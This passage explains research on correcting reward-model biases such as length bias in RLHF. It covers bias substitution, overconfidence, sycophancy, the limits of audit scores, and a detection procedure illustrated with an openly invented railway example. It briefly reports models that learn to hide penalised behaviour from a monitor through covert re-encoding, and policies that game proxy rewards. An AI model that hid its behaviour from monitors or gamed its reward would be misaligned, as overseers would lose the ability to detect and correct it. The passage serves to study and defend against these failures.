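AUROC is the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model with the largest penalty became more confident as its answers to open questions got worse. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, which shows that the penalty caused the changes.

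Lamparth and colleagues argue that confidence rose because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Suppose a reward model gives a careful 200-token reply 10 points and an overconfident 150-token reply 9. With λ = 4, the careful reply loses 8 points and the overconfident one loses 6, so the overconfident reply now scores higher, 3 to 2. This explanation is plausible for confidence, but accuracy could have fallen for a separate reason, such as the penalty removing reasoning that helped the model find the right answer.

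Shorter replies may also be more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic replies, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

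Penalising behaviour that a monitor can see may similarly teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier case of substitution from a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and others, which found covert re-encoding under a monitor.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true reward rises and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once you know the reply's other features.

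| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They place the GRPO experiment in the bottom right cell. Another class covers corrections whose outcome depends on the audit distribution used to estimate them. For example, a developer might correct length bias successfully when estimating it from human ratings but overcorrect when estimating it from a model's ratings.

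### Why audit scores can't confirm success

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on this distribution can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every reply in it. They construct four cases that have the same audit data, reward model and correction, and differ only in the starting policy. Every audit score is the same in all four cases, but training leads to four different outcomes.

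A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is the sum of a reply's content, length and confidence, and true reward depends only on content. If these features are normally distributed in the starting policy's replies, removing length from the reward changes the average of each feature after training by

−Cov(length, feature) / β

where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and the covariance is the one in the starting policy's replies. With β = 1, four starting policies could give these results:

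| Cov(length, content) | Cov(length, confidence) | Change in content | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | Harmful bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by the same amount in every row if the variance of length is the same. Shortening a policy's long replies removes content if those replies tend to have more of it, and raises confidence if they tend to hedge.

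The proof relies on the audit replies coming from a source other than the starting policy, as they do in most tests of reward models. A developer who audited the starting policy's own replies could estimate both covariances and, in this example, predict the outcome. Real policies are less predictable because the relations can change during training, as the relation between reward and length did in Park and colleagues' DPO experiment.

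Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the replies unchanged, but has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. A correction that increases the scale can therefore make the policy drift much further from the reference model without changing the correction's accuracy score.

To see how published methods perform under optimisation, Lamparth and colleagues retested a length correction by Zeyu Huang and others. Across all AlpacaEval replies, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter replies higher, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics questions, best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

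Their survey of 30 published methods found none with enough evidence to confirm successful mitigation:

- Five had a fall in true reward in at least one setting, including Fein and colleagues' direction removal, which still improved results with four of five reward models.
- Twelve reported better replies from the optimised policy but did not check enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not measure the change in true reward after optimisation.

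None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's replies, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. Some of the methods may have worked even though the results don't show it.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify which outcome in the table occurred, given replies from the policies trained with and without the correction, a measure of their true reward, and measurements of the other spurious features. In practice, the developer has to estimate true reward and can never list every feature, so a good result rules out substitution only among the features measured. The comparison can also miss changes that leave an average the same.

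For practical tests, they recommend using best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two different starting models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-n takes less compute but, as in the padding model, can miss problems that appear only when training changes the policy.

### A detection procedure

These results suggest a way to catch decoupling during training:

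1. Before training, write a coding guide for informativeness and choose the thresholds for stopping.
2. At regular intervals, collect replies from the current policy to prompts that it has not trained on. When testing a correction, do the same for a policy trained without it.
3. Measure the metric, each of its parts, and features that it doesn't target, such as factual errors, stated confidence and sycophancy.
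4. Have people code a random sample without knowing which version wrote each reply. Keep their scores out of the training reward.
5. Stop when the metric keeps rising but the human score doesn't, or when an untargeted feature crosses its threshold. Return to the last version that passed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to use held-out human judgements and calibration checks as well as the reward model's score. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds rewards from features such as length, repetition and relevance, and checks during training whether these rewards rise with a gold reward.

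Suppose a railway company trains its assistant on a metric that combines length and emotional words:

Metric = ½ × min(words / 60, 1) + ½ × min(emotional words / 5, 1)

At each check, two people code 200 replies for informativeness from 0 to 2. If scores vary between replies with a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.06, so a difference of 0.12 is unlikely to be chance. Software also checks the train times in 2,000 replies against the timetable. The company might choose these thresholds, which are only illustrative:

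- Informativeness falls 0.12 below its best value.
- Replies grow by more than 25% between checks while informativeness rises by less than 0.12.
- The share of replies with a wrong train time rises by more than 2 percentage points from the start.

The results in this table are also invented.

| Training step | Words | Emotional words | Metric | Informativeness | Wrong train time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
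| 0 | 24 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 6% |
| 100 | 36 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.42 | 6% |
| 200 | 48 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 11% |
| 300 | 57 | 4 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 15% |

The company should stop at step 200 and return to the version from step 100. Replies have grown by a third with no clear gain in informativeness, and errors have risen by 5 points. If the company had waited for informativeness to fall, it would have continued to step 300. A rule against any growth in length would have prevented the extra words between steps 0 and 100, which were probably worthwhile.

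Human coding is slow. If each reply takes a minute, one check takes two coders nearly seven hours in total, and each new purpose requires a new coding guide. Stopping training when fresh human ratings decline is simple but expensive, according to Moskovitz and colleagues.

A model judge could code thousands of replies quickly, but it may have the same biases as the reward model. If both give padded replies higher scores, the judge's score will keep rising with the metric and the procedure won't detect any decoupling. The company can test for these biases by giving the judge the same answer with and without padding or extra sympathy, and by comparing its scores with the human coders' on replies from the latest policy.

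Using a measure repeatedly to decide when to stop also makes it a target. With 200 replies per version, each average has a standard error of about 0.04. If a developer codes 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 0.08 too high on average. New prompts and fresh coding remove this error, which is a case of regressional Goodhart. If the coders share a preference, such as for a friendly tone, repeated selection will favour versions that match it even with new prompts and fresh coding. The company can reduce this risk by reserving some prompts and a separate group of coders for a single final test. If it uses the result to choose another version, it will need a new test.
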